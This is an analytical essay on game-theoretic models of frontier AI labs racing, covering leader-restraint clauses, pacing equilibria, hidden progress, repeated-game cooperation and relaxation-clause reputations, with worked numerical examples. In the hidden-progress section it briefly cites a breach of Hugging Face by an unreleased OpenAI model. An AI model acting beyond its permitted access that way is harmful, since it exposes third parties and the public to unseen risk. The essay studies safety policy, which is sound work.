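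An agreement might also require a gap between rivals that is neither very large nor very small. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) considered a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards of being first are high, the rivals could avoid a race only within a certain range of gaps. This pact differs from Anthropic's clause because the leader gives the follower something in exchange for its restraint.

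### More companies and a shared catastrophe

The number of competitors matters separately from how often the lead changes, since one of ten labs could stay in front for years. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Development becomes faster, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

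When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but below the critical level it can also make the result safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions.

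According to the same account, a convincing promise by one firm to be slower and safer can help, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. This is an argument for commitments that hold even when rivals are close. A leader-restraint clause would lapse in a close race, so rivals would have less reason to slow down.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, showed that the size of a catastrophe may not deter a race if everyone suffers it equally. Suppose a successful AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to anyone else. Whoever goes first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each competitor loses 1,000. A company that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If its rival deploys first, the company can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying first is better by 80, and the difference would still be 80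 if each competitor lost 10,000 in the catastrophe.

The cost of the catastrophe doesn't affect a company's decision because the company faces it either way, so a worse catastrophe makes the expected result more harmful without changing what the companies do. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which they deploy despite an expected loss. A large enough private penalty for unsafe deployment would remove these conditions, and so would sharing enough of the prize with the loser.

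If the rival were willing to wait, both companies would get zero, which is far better than −120. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival will deploy if the company does not, and that waiting would not make the catastrophe less likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a state that pauses can reduce the total risk, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back. The same disagreement arises over marginal risk in the companies' frameworks.

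A company can also learn from a rival that deploys first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy too early, because they want a first-mover advantage, or wait too long, because they want to learn from a rival's experience. Early deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. A company that loses little by going second and can learn a lot from the leader may be glad to let a rival go first.

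*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons a company might develop AI faster than is best for everyone: it values the future too little, ignores the harm to others, or wants to beat competitors. A change in the ranking would most directly affect the desire to beat competitors. The other two reasons could still lead a company with no close rivals to move too fast, so a stable lead would not by itself make it careful. The paper holds each company's share of research constant, so it does not show what would happen if the lead passed from one company to another.

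### How lead changes relate to gaps

Applied to AI labs, these models suggest that a stable leader is safer only if it is well ahead. In the *Racing to the Precipice* example, a lab that always leads by one month is more likely to cause a disaster than either of two labs that take turns leading by six months. Armstrong and colleagues' formula does not depend on who led before or how long the lead has lasted.

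At a given pace of progress, more frequent lead changes tend to mean smaller gaps between labs. If two labs take turns setting a record that rises by 14 ECI points a year, a change every seven weeks puts each new leader about 1.9 points ahead, and a change every six months puts it seven points ahead. If progress were twice as fast, the lead could still change every seven weeks, but each gap would be about 3.8 points. Frequent changes can occur with large gaps when progress is fast or comes in jumps.

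Because labs keep some models private, two labs that take turns leading on public benchmarks may be equally advanced. If both knew this, they would have as much reason to race as labs that tied on every benchmark. If they instead trusted the public scores, the leading lab might be more careful than its actual position justified, and would probably be safer as a result.

Frequent lead changes can also affect what labs believe about the race. A lab that has seen several leaders overtaken has reason to think it can catch up, and in a patent race, followers keep spending when they have that hope. But the same history might suggest that a small lead today is a poor guide to who will win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the race would be less decisive, so labs would have less reason to cut corners on safety for a few weeks' advantage, even though they might spend more on research. Which effect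 is stronger probably depends on how near labs think the finish is, since a lab that expects the next lead to be the last has no reason to wait for another chance to lead.

In most of these models, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot slow down while ahead and speed up when a rival gets close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed as the race goes on.

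## A model in which the leader can pause and the follower can catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Its main lesson is that a company may give up its lead out of self-interest, but usually only if it expects its rival to slow down after catching up. In their model, a small lead is easier to give up than a large one, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Their two main strategies never produce a lead change, because a follower can draw level but cannot overtake a leader that is racing. Any conclusions about leapfrogging are therefore partly inference.

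### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

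A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a hazard rate (a probability per unit of time) that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove this danger at once, because the firm remains above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

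Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises profit for both. Firms discount future profit at a rate *r*. They ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they took some of it into account.

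The analysis centres on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader expects this and chooses its best response, which may be to slow down and wait. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both move at speed *g* and stay safe.

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold and, whatever the starting point, neither firm could gain by changing its strategy.

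### When firms race and when they pace

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Theorem 1 compares it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov perfect equilibrium keeps level firms pacing at the threshold forever.
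- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Each cutoff is the extra profit growth from racing at speed 1 instead of pacing at speed *g*. If the rival speeds up too, each unit of progress adds only α − β to the growth rate, because the rival's progress offsets some of the gain. If the rival will race either way, each unit of the firm's extra progress adds the full α. Racing is worthwhile when the extra growth exceeds the hazard.

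In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. For level firms at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448. Each firm would rather they both pace, but prefers to race if the other always will, which is close to the assurance game.

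The time unit has no fixed length. If it is ten years, firms in the example discount profit at 30% a year and face a 9% annual hazard when they race. Pacing is then worth four years of current profit, and racing is worth about three and a half. With a shorter unit, all the periods below would shrink in proportion.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms profit more from racing together than from pacing together, so they face no dilemma. This is true at a hazard of 0.4, or 4% a year, even though racing together then carries a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. A promise to hold back if the other firm does would not help, because neither firm wants both to hold back. Only concern for the public or a penalty would change their choice.

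Faster progress on safety favours pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium with a constant hazard of 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

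### What a pause is worth to the leader

The same example shows why a leader's pause depends on what the follower does. Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold and 0.1 ahead, which is a year of full-speed progress if the time unit is ten years. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the follower races, the follower catches up in 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 time units, or two years.

During that time the leader's profit stays flat, since its own progress adds to profit at the same rate as the rival's reduces it. With discounting, the period is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504 per unit of its initial profit. Everything after the firms draw level counts for e^(−0.6) = 0.5488 as much as it would today. The total depends on what happens then:

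| Leader's choice | Follower's choice after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, then race | Keeps racing | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
| Slow down, then pace | Paces | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

The leader loses slightly if it slows down and its rival never does, but it gains more than that if the rival slows down too. The public benefits in either case. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster in the first time unit is 59% if the firms race from the start, 51% if they race only after the leader's slowdown, and zero if both slow down.

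A clause that restrains the leader until the rival catches up covers only the first part of this sequence. Unless something else restrains both firms once they are level, the leader gets the worst of the three results. Anthropic's separate promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures could provide part of that restraint, but it binds only Anthropic.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when one firm credibly restrains itself, its rivals slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Neither result covers a follower that first catches up and then decides whether to stop, which is the situation a leader-restraint clause would create.

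### Why a larger lead is harder to give up

A leader with a larger lead must wait longer before both firms pace together, and it loses more profit to the follower's progress. The table extends the example with a constant hazard of 0.9. In it, the leader is at the threshold and expects the follower, once it catches up, either to pace or to race forever. The final column gives the lowest probability of pacing at which the slowdown is worthwhile.

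| Lead | Time until the follower catches up | Probability of pacing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No probability is high enough |

Even if the leader were certain that the follower would pace, it would give up a lead of at most about 0.29, which is almost three years of full-speed progress with a ten-year time unit. A leader further ahead would race forever, even though both firms would pace if they were level.

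*Racing to the Precipice* gave the opposite result, because a leader with a large gap could take full precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back loses its advantage steadily. Which model fits better depends on what safety requires. Extra testing that delays a release by a few weeks might leave a large lead mostly intact, but waiting years for alignment research would not.

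This strengthens the case for a leader-restraint clause in one respect. At intermediate levels of danger, a leader far in front would otherwise race, so a binding promise would change its behaviour. But the leader would give up a lot by keeping the promise, and a company that writes and interprets its own clause might find reasons not to apply it. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the promise no longer conflicts with the leader's interests, because a leader at the threshold prefers pacing however large its lead.

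Whether the firms pause also depends on how far they are already above the threshold. With the same constant hazard, level firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above it, which means waiting no more than 0.12 time units, or about 15 months, for safety to catch up. If they are further above it, they would lose too much by pausing, and both race forever even under the pacing strategy. If capabilities were already well beyond what safety research could handle by the time Anthropic had a highly capable model, its leader-restraint clause would come into force just when a pause was least attractive to the company.

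### Threats and taking turns

Firms could also base their choices on the full history of the race. Their plans can form a subgame perfect equilibrium as long as each firm's plan remains in its own interest after any sequence of events. One such plan is a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever.

Proposition 3 covers cases where the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. In these cases, permanent pacing is possible if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together at every capability level they will pass through. The grim trigger achieves permanent pacing whenever this condition holds. Its threat to race is credible because once one firm races, racing is also the other's best response.

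With the profit formula above, the condition is the same as the lower cutoff in Theorem 1, so the threat of permanent racing doesn't make pacing possible at any lower level of danger. With other profit formulas, the requirement to look ahead can rule out pacing today, because permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium if both firms know that racing will become more attractive than pacing at some future level of capability. A widely expected breakthrough with a very large commercial reward could have this effect.

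When danger is low, racing can also be the only equilibrium outcome. Theorem 2 shows that if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, level firms at the threshold race forever in every subgame perfect equilibrium. With α = 2 and β = 1, firms discount heavily enough when the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds 5.

In some histories, firms can earn more than they would by pacing. In Proposition 2, they take turns: one races while the other waits, and then the waiting firm races past its rival, so the lead changes with each turn. Each firm waits its turn because any departure from this pattern would start a permanent race.

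Taking turns benefits the firms but isn't safe. It requires the discount rate plus a constant hazard to be less than α. That isn't true in the main example (3 + 0.9 is more than 2), but it would be if the discount rate were 1.2 and the hazard 0.6. Racing together would then be worth 1.25 to each firm, pacing together 1.43, and taking turns more than 5. But in the sequence Fudenberg and Koh use for their proof, the first turn alone would last four time units and carry a 91% chance of disaster (1 − e^(−0.6 × 4)). The firms accept this because profit grows so quickly for a firm that races alone. An orderly exchange of the lead can therefore be a sign that companies are cooperating, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone else safer.

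### Hidden progress

All these results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, so that a firm's progress affects profits and danger only after the lag. Both firms start out pacing, and each knows the other is.

A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) during the lag before its rival can respond. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm's profit is permanently e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) times what it would be in a race that started level.

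With the parameters of the main example and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

1/2.4 − e^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)

The 2.4 is the rate at which the value of the cheating firm's profit shrinks before the rival responds, after allowing for growth, discounting and the hazard. The 2.9 is the corresponding rate once both firms race. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it can last only if the expression is no greater than 0.4. That gives a longest lag of 0.61 time units. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

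| Constant hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

With a ten-year time unit, the longest lag is about six years when the annual hazard is 9%, but only ten and a half months when it is 6%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms think the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. When the hazard is very high, a firm would not want to race even if nobody could detect it.

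Labs' ability to sustain a pause depends less on how often the top of a public leaderboard changes than on how quickly they can discover that a rival has sped up. Two labs could swap places every month and still sustain a pause if each could see the other's internal progress. If rivals could hide a year's work, even a lab that had led for years might be unable to sustain one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

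Publishing capability findings lets rivals share in a lab's progress, not just see it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if all labs publish these findings immediately, they slow to the pace they would choose jointly. No lab can then get ahead, so no threat of retaliation is necessary. In practice, according to the paper, publication is delayed, leaves some research private and also helps foreign rivals.

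In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a deployment lag, a hidden AI system cannot cause a disaster until its developer deploys it. This omits an important danger, because real internal systems can cause harm earlier, as the breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model showed. If hidden progress is dangerous from the start, a firm has less to gain by racing in secret, but the public is exposed to a risk it cannot see.

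### When stopping is permanent

A pause that a company can end at any time is a weaker commitment than closing down a line of research. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies permanent stops. In its model, two firms develop at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm keeps earning from the technology it already has.

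If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent. In one example, a firm's profit grows by 30% for each unit of technology, and a firm that pulls ahead of a level rival also gains market share, which initially adds another 50%. The firms always stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.8. Without the contest for market share, they would stop at a hazard of 0.3.

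This result changes if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices and stops too. In the paper's main numerical example, racing forever is worth 1.18 per unit of current profit and an immediate joint stop is worth 10. Stopping first is worth 4.68 if the rival takes an average of one time unit to notice, 1.18 if it takes 15, and 0.74 if it never notices. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 units. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

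That limit looks high because racing is extremely dangerous in this example. If the time unit is a year, racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within the first year, so firms have little to lose by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest average delay would fall from 15 years to seven.

Faster detection can also backfire if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive, a joint stop and racing forever are both possible. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium leads to disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

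The middle range is dangerous because each firm loses little by checking on its rival, so it would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. A firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon enough only when news travels even faster. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that quick detection may not solve the problem on its own. Relaxation clauses and promises to match competitors face a related difficulty, since a company that waits for strong evidence about its rivals may have rivals that are also waiting.

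In the July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also discussed dangers that continue after development stops, so that stopping avoids only further increases in risk. Suppose each extra unit of technology adds 0.1 to a permanent hazard and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm stops if its profit growth per unit is no more than 0.1/(0.1 + the current hazard). If profit grows by 30% per unit, the firm stops when the hazard is 0.1, because the limit is 50%. When the hazard is 0.9, the limit is only 10%, and the firm continues because it already expects a disaster and has little future profit to protect.

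The safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers a way out of this trap because waiting eventually makes existing technology safe. Whether companies find restraint attractive may therefore depend on whether they believe safety research will catch up.

### What sudden jumps would change

Both papers describe two firms with the same top speed and smooth progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower can catch up only if the leader slows down. In practice, there are more than two frontier labs, and several have taken the lead with a single release while the previous leader was still developing at speed. Neither paper shows what happens when firms expect such lead changes, so the following is an inference from the earlier example, with a constant hazard of 0.9.

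Frequent jumps could make the leader more willing to pause, because a lab that sees its lead as temporary has less reason to take risks to keep it. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and knows that the follower will draw level within 0.2 time units whatever the leader does. If the leader races until then, and both race afterwards, its position is worth 0.3265 instead of 0.3448, because it loses the advantage it was racing to protect. Slowing down until the follower catches up is still worth 0.3396, even if both firms race afterwards, so the leader would now choose to slow down without any promise from its rival.

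Large jumps could also end an existing pause. If two firms were level at the threshold and one suddenly moved ahead by 0.03, it would still prefer to wait for its rival and for safety to catch up. If the jump were larger than about 0.04, which is five months of full-speed progress if one unit of time is ten years, the new leader would prefer to race forever. It would have a valuable lead to protect and would already be above the threshold, where waiting is dangerous. This assumes that both firms treat the jump as a single surprise. If they expected more jumps, the new leader might value its position less.

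These two effects suggest that many small lead changes are more compatible with restraint than a few large ones, at least when the firms start near the threshold. The size of each jump relative to the state of safety research probably matters more than how often the lead changes.

Jumps would be harder to manage if firms could not see each other's internal work. A rival that suddenly released a much better model might have had a lucky breakthrough while keeping its promise, or it might have been racing in secret for months. Under a grim trigger, either case would lead to a permanent race. For an agreement to survive lucky breakthroughs, firms would need to respond more forgivingly, but that would also make secret racing more attractive.

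## Repeated games: does taking turns in front help agreements last?

Frequent lead changes can make it easier for labs to keep an agreement that binds whoever is ahead, because each leader expects to be a follower soon. This works only if followers benefit from the agreement too, and it fails if one lead is likely to be decisive. Frequent changes also make it harder to tell whether a lab cheated or got lucky, and whether its excuse is good.

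### The case for taking turns

The closest theory comes from politics, where parties alternate in government and cannot bind themselves to future policies. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, describes two parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. The party that tolerates more inflation would like to promise tighter policy, which would lower inflation and improve its chances of re-election. Voters don't believe the promise, because the party would have no reason to keep it once in office.

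Repetition can solve this problem. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) summarises Alesina's earlier finding that if politicians hold office for a limited time, each party follows its preferred policy, even if it cares far more about winning than about policy. But if the two parties face each other indefinitely, concern for their reputations can sustain a partial or complete compromise.

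Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, found that compromise is easier when power changes hands often. In their model, several groups produce goods, and the group in power decides how to divide them. It can take everything, but the other groups can respond by producing nothing whenever they are out of power. Each group has the same probability of staying in power from one period to the next, and the others are equally likely to replace it. The higher the probability of staying, the fewer fully efficient divisions the groups can sustain, and the more patient they must be to sustain any.

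A group that shares gets the same income whether or not it is in power, so the value of sharing doesn't depend on how long power lasts. Grabbing everything is worth more to a group that is likely to stay in power, because that group will suffer less from the others' response.

This contradicts the economist Mancur Olson's argument about "stationary bandits". A bandit who expects to stay takes only part of what people produce, so they keep producing, while one who expects to leave soon takes everything. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Olson's argument assumes a group can benefit from good behaviour only while it is in power. In the lecture *Political Compromise*, Acemoglu (2017) adds that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu and Mugabe were among the most kleptocratic, though a few examples can't settle the matter.

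The threat of losing power may be enough, even if power never changes hands. In another model from the lecture, party A's favourite policy lies a distance *a* to one side of what the median voter wants, and party B's lies a smaller distance *b* to the other side. Voters keep A in office while it follows the middle policy and switch to B permanently if it doesn't. A complies if its discount factor is at least

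*a*² / (*a* + *b*)²

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the minimum is 0.44. If *b* is 1.9 instead, the minimum falls to 0.26, because losing office to a party with such different aims is worse for A. No voters can demote a leading AI lab for breaking a safety promise, and although customers could leave, they would do so only if they noticed and cared.

An AI lab that expects to be behind by next year has a similar reason to accept a rule that binds whoever leads. It gives up some profit now in return for its rival's restraint later. This reasoning supports only a rule that every likely leader has accepted. Anthropic's leader-restraint clause binds only Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot expect the next leader to show restraint in return.

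### The case against

Olson's argument still works if a lab that loses the lead has little left to gain from the agreement. The people who run a lab may also have shorter horizons than the lab. Alesina and Spear model a party as a series of politicians, each of whom can be president only once. A president who cannot serve again has no reason to compromise, although the party would benefit. The party's next candidate can solve this by compensating the president for moderation, but will do so only if the candidate expects the same treatment later. A chief executive who plans to leave soon, or whose pay depends on this year's valuation, may likewise care less than the company about how rivals will behave in three years.

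A leader that expects to fall behind may also use its advantage while it can. Powell (2004) cites earlier work showing that rapid shifts in military power can lead to war if states cannot commit to an agreement. The declining state may prefer to fight now because it fears that its rival will demand more once the rival is stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no group can influence who holds power next, but AI labs compete to influence who leads next.

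The timing of negotiations can also matter. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* models parties whose policies affect their future strength. They always reach a compromise if an election is far enough away, but when one is near, they may leave a policy undecided for a long time, even though an immediate decision would be more efficient. By analogy, labs might find it hardest to agree on safety rules just before major releases that could change their ranking. If such releases come every few weeks, there may never be a good time for labs to negotiate.

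Leaders can also make choices whose effects outlast their lead. Cunha and Ornelas (2017), in *The Limits of Political Compromise*, study governments that are tempted to overspend. An earlier version, *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, found that fierce competition for office helps parties restrain themselves if a government cannot change what its successor inherits. If governments can borrow, the same competition can destroy that restraint. The 2017 version concludes that a society should limit either political turnover or public debt, but not both.

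A lab can leave its successors something like a debt by publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall, or by using a brief lead in automated research to build a lasting lead. The argument for taking turns is therefore weakest for models that automate AI research, the kind that Anthropic's clause covers.

### A worked example

To see how these arguments trade off, suppose two labs agree that whichever is ahead will hold back. Each earns 4 a quarter while the agreement lasts. If a leader breaks it, the agreement ends for good, and from then on the lab in front earns 6 a quarter and the other earns nothing. Together the labs earn more under the agreement (8 a quarter instead of 6), but the current leader earns more now by breaking it (6 instead of 4).

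A payoff next quarter is worth 95% of the same payoff now. At the end of each quarter, the current lead proves final with probability *f*, which ends the rivalry. Otherwise, the lead changes with probability *c*. Holding back affects neither probability. The effective discount factor is *d* = 0.95 × (1 − *f*).

For the leader, keeping the agreement is worth 4/(1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth

3/(1 − *d*) + 3/(1 − *d*(1 − 2*c*))

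The first part is half of all future profits from racing. The second is the value of starting in front, which shrinks as lead changes become more likely. The leader keeps the agreement if

*c* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*

If no lead is ever final, keeping the agreement is worth 80. Breaking it is worth 120 if the lead never changes, 72.5 if it has a 10% chance of changing each quarter, and 63 if it has a 50% chance. A permanent leader would always break the agreement, because it would never need its rival's restraint.

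The next table shows how a higher chance of a final lead raises the chance of a lead change that the agreement needs.

| Chance per quarter that the lead is final | Minimum chance per quarter of a lead change |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | No chance is high enough |

The size of the final prize makes no difference here, because the leader is equally likely to win it whether or not it keeps the agreement. The size matters a great deal if only racing can make a lead permanent. Suppose a leader that races has a 5% chance each quarter of ending the rivalry and winning an extra prize, while labs that keep the agreement have no chance. If the lead has a 25% chance of changing each quarter, the leader will break the agreement for a prize above about 145, or 36 quarters of its earnings under the agreement. If the lead has only a 5% chance of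 changing, a prize of about 85 is enough. Frequent lead changes still help the agreement last, but a leader that expects a large enough prize will race anyway.

The result reverses if followers get nothing from the agreement. Suppose a lab that loses the lead never earns anything again. While it leads, it earns 4 a quarter if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it earns 6 once and then 2 a quarter, because customers trust it less. It will keep the promise only if 0.95 × (1 − *c*) is at least 0.5, so *c*, the chance of losing the lead, can be at most 47% a quarter. Here a more stable lead makes the promise easier to keep, as Olson would expect. Real labs are somewhere in between, since those behind the leader still have paying customers and can retake the lead.

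### When one lab leads most of the time

The example assumes that both labs are equally likely to lose the lead, but frontier labs have not been. Between February 2024 and August 2026, when OpenAI led on Epoch AI's scores, another lab was ahead three months later about 29% of the time. When Anthropic or Google led, this happened about 92% of the time.

If we put those figures into the example, treat OpenAI's competitors as a single rival and assume that no lead is final, breaking the agreement is worth about 92 to OpenAI when it leads. It would therefore reject an equal split, which is worth 80. Breaking the agreement is worth only about 33 to the rival when it leads. OpenAI would need at least 4.6 of the 8 that the labs earn each quarter, while the rival would accept as little as 1.6. Those minimums add up to less than 8, so the two could still agree on an unequal split.

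Dixit, Grossman and Gul reached a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Political Compromise* (1998) about two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed sum. The party in power decides the division, and each party's strength changes over time. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last came to power. A lab with a shrinking lead might therefore expect to keep the favourable terms it won when its lead was largest.

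Dixit and colleagues also found that requiring a supermajority, which is meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise. One possible reason is that the rule protects parties if cooperation fails, so they fear that failure less. A weak outside limit on racing could undermine a voluntary agreement between labs in the same way, though a limit strong enough to make racing safe would also make the agreement less necessary.

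The lab that leads most often has the least reason to accept a rule that binds the leader, unless the labs divide their profits in a way that suits it. AI labs can't easily do this. A pledge to share enormous profits, like the windfall clause, would instead help give followers a reason to cooperate.

### Why honest labs may punish each other

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone knows whether the leader is keeping the agreement. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly increased production or that demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price falls below an agreed level, compete for a fixed period, and then cooperate again.

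In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war begins with bad luck. The firms know this but start price wars anyway, because a firm that expected to be forgiven would cheat. Clarke (1983) credits the economist George Stigler with the underlying idea that what looks like cheating may just be an unusual observation.

For AI labs, the equivalent of a low price might be a rival's unexpectedly large improvement. Suppose two evenly matched labs each earn 4 per quarter when both hold back and 3 when both race. A lab that secretly races earns 6 that quarter. The discount factor is again 0.95. If labs always detected cheating and never made a mistake, the threat of racing for three quarters would deter it, and they would never have to carry out the threat.

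Now suppose the labs have only a noisy signal, which gives an alarm in 40% of quarters when a lab cheats and in 5% when neither does. To deter cheating, each alarm must now trigger at least 11 quarters of racing. Honest labs would cooperate for an average of 20 quarters between false alarms, so they would spend 35% of their time racing (11 out of 31 quarters). If the false alarm rate rose to 10%, even the threat of racing forever would not deter cheating, because the labs would expect a false alarm to end cooperation soon anyway and would have too little to lose by cheating.

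Frequent lead changes can make this signal less reliable. It is unusual for a rival to suddenly overtake a lab that has led for two years, and a secret sprint is one plausible explanation. But another lead change is poor evidence of cheating if labs overtake each other every few months while keeping the agreement. The labs could treat only more surprising lead changes as suspicious, but then they would miss more real cheating.

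The firms in Green and Porter's model also agree in advance when a punitive price war will end. OpenAI's relaxation clause has no end date, so a relaxation based on a mistake could last much longer than a price war.

### What an excuse reveals

Governments and the public can also hold a company to its promises by no longer trusting it once it breaks them. In reputation theory, observers don't know what type of player they face. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, considers a player who might be a "commitment type" that always follows a certain strategy. Even a small chance of this can benefit a patient player of another type, who can build a reputation by behaving the same way. Schmidt proves this for games in which the players' interests conflict in a specific way, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to safety promises.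 But by the same reasoning, an opportunistic company has an incentive to act like a sincere one, as long as observers can recognise a broken promise.

It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a conditional commitment than an unconditional one. A company that lowers its safeguards may have kept its word if the commitment included a clause that allowed this.

Suppose observers initially think there is an 80% chance that a company is sincere. A sincere company uses its relaxation clause whenever a real trigger occurs, and only then. An opportunistic one does the same, but in 30% of years without a real trigger it also finds an ambiguous event to use as an excuse. Observers cannot check whether a trigger was real. The annual chance of a real trigger is 7% in a stable race and 40% with frequent lead changes, as in the simplest version of the earlier calculation. The first row is a comparison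 case in which the promise is unconditional, and a sincere company has a 2% chance of breaking it in a given year and an opportunistic one a 30% chance.

| What observers see in one year | Chance if sincere | Chance if opportunistic | Observers' belief that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks an unconditional promise | 2% | 30% | Falls from 80% to 21% |
| It uses a relaxation clause in a stable race | 7% | 35% | Falls from 80% to 45% |
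| It uses a relaxation clause when the lead changes often | 40% | 58% | Falls from 80% to 73% |

The last figure is (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.58). When valid excuses are common, observers learn little about a company when it uses one. Even after three such years, they would put the chance that it was sincere at 57%, which is higher than after a single relaxation in the stable race.

A relaxation clause is partly meant to let a sincere company respond to a careless rival, when it has to, without losing its reputation. But the clause protects an opportunistic company just as well, which removes much of that company's reason to keep its commitments. If most triggers came from companies that never lead, excuses to relax would be common even if the lead rarely changed hands.

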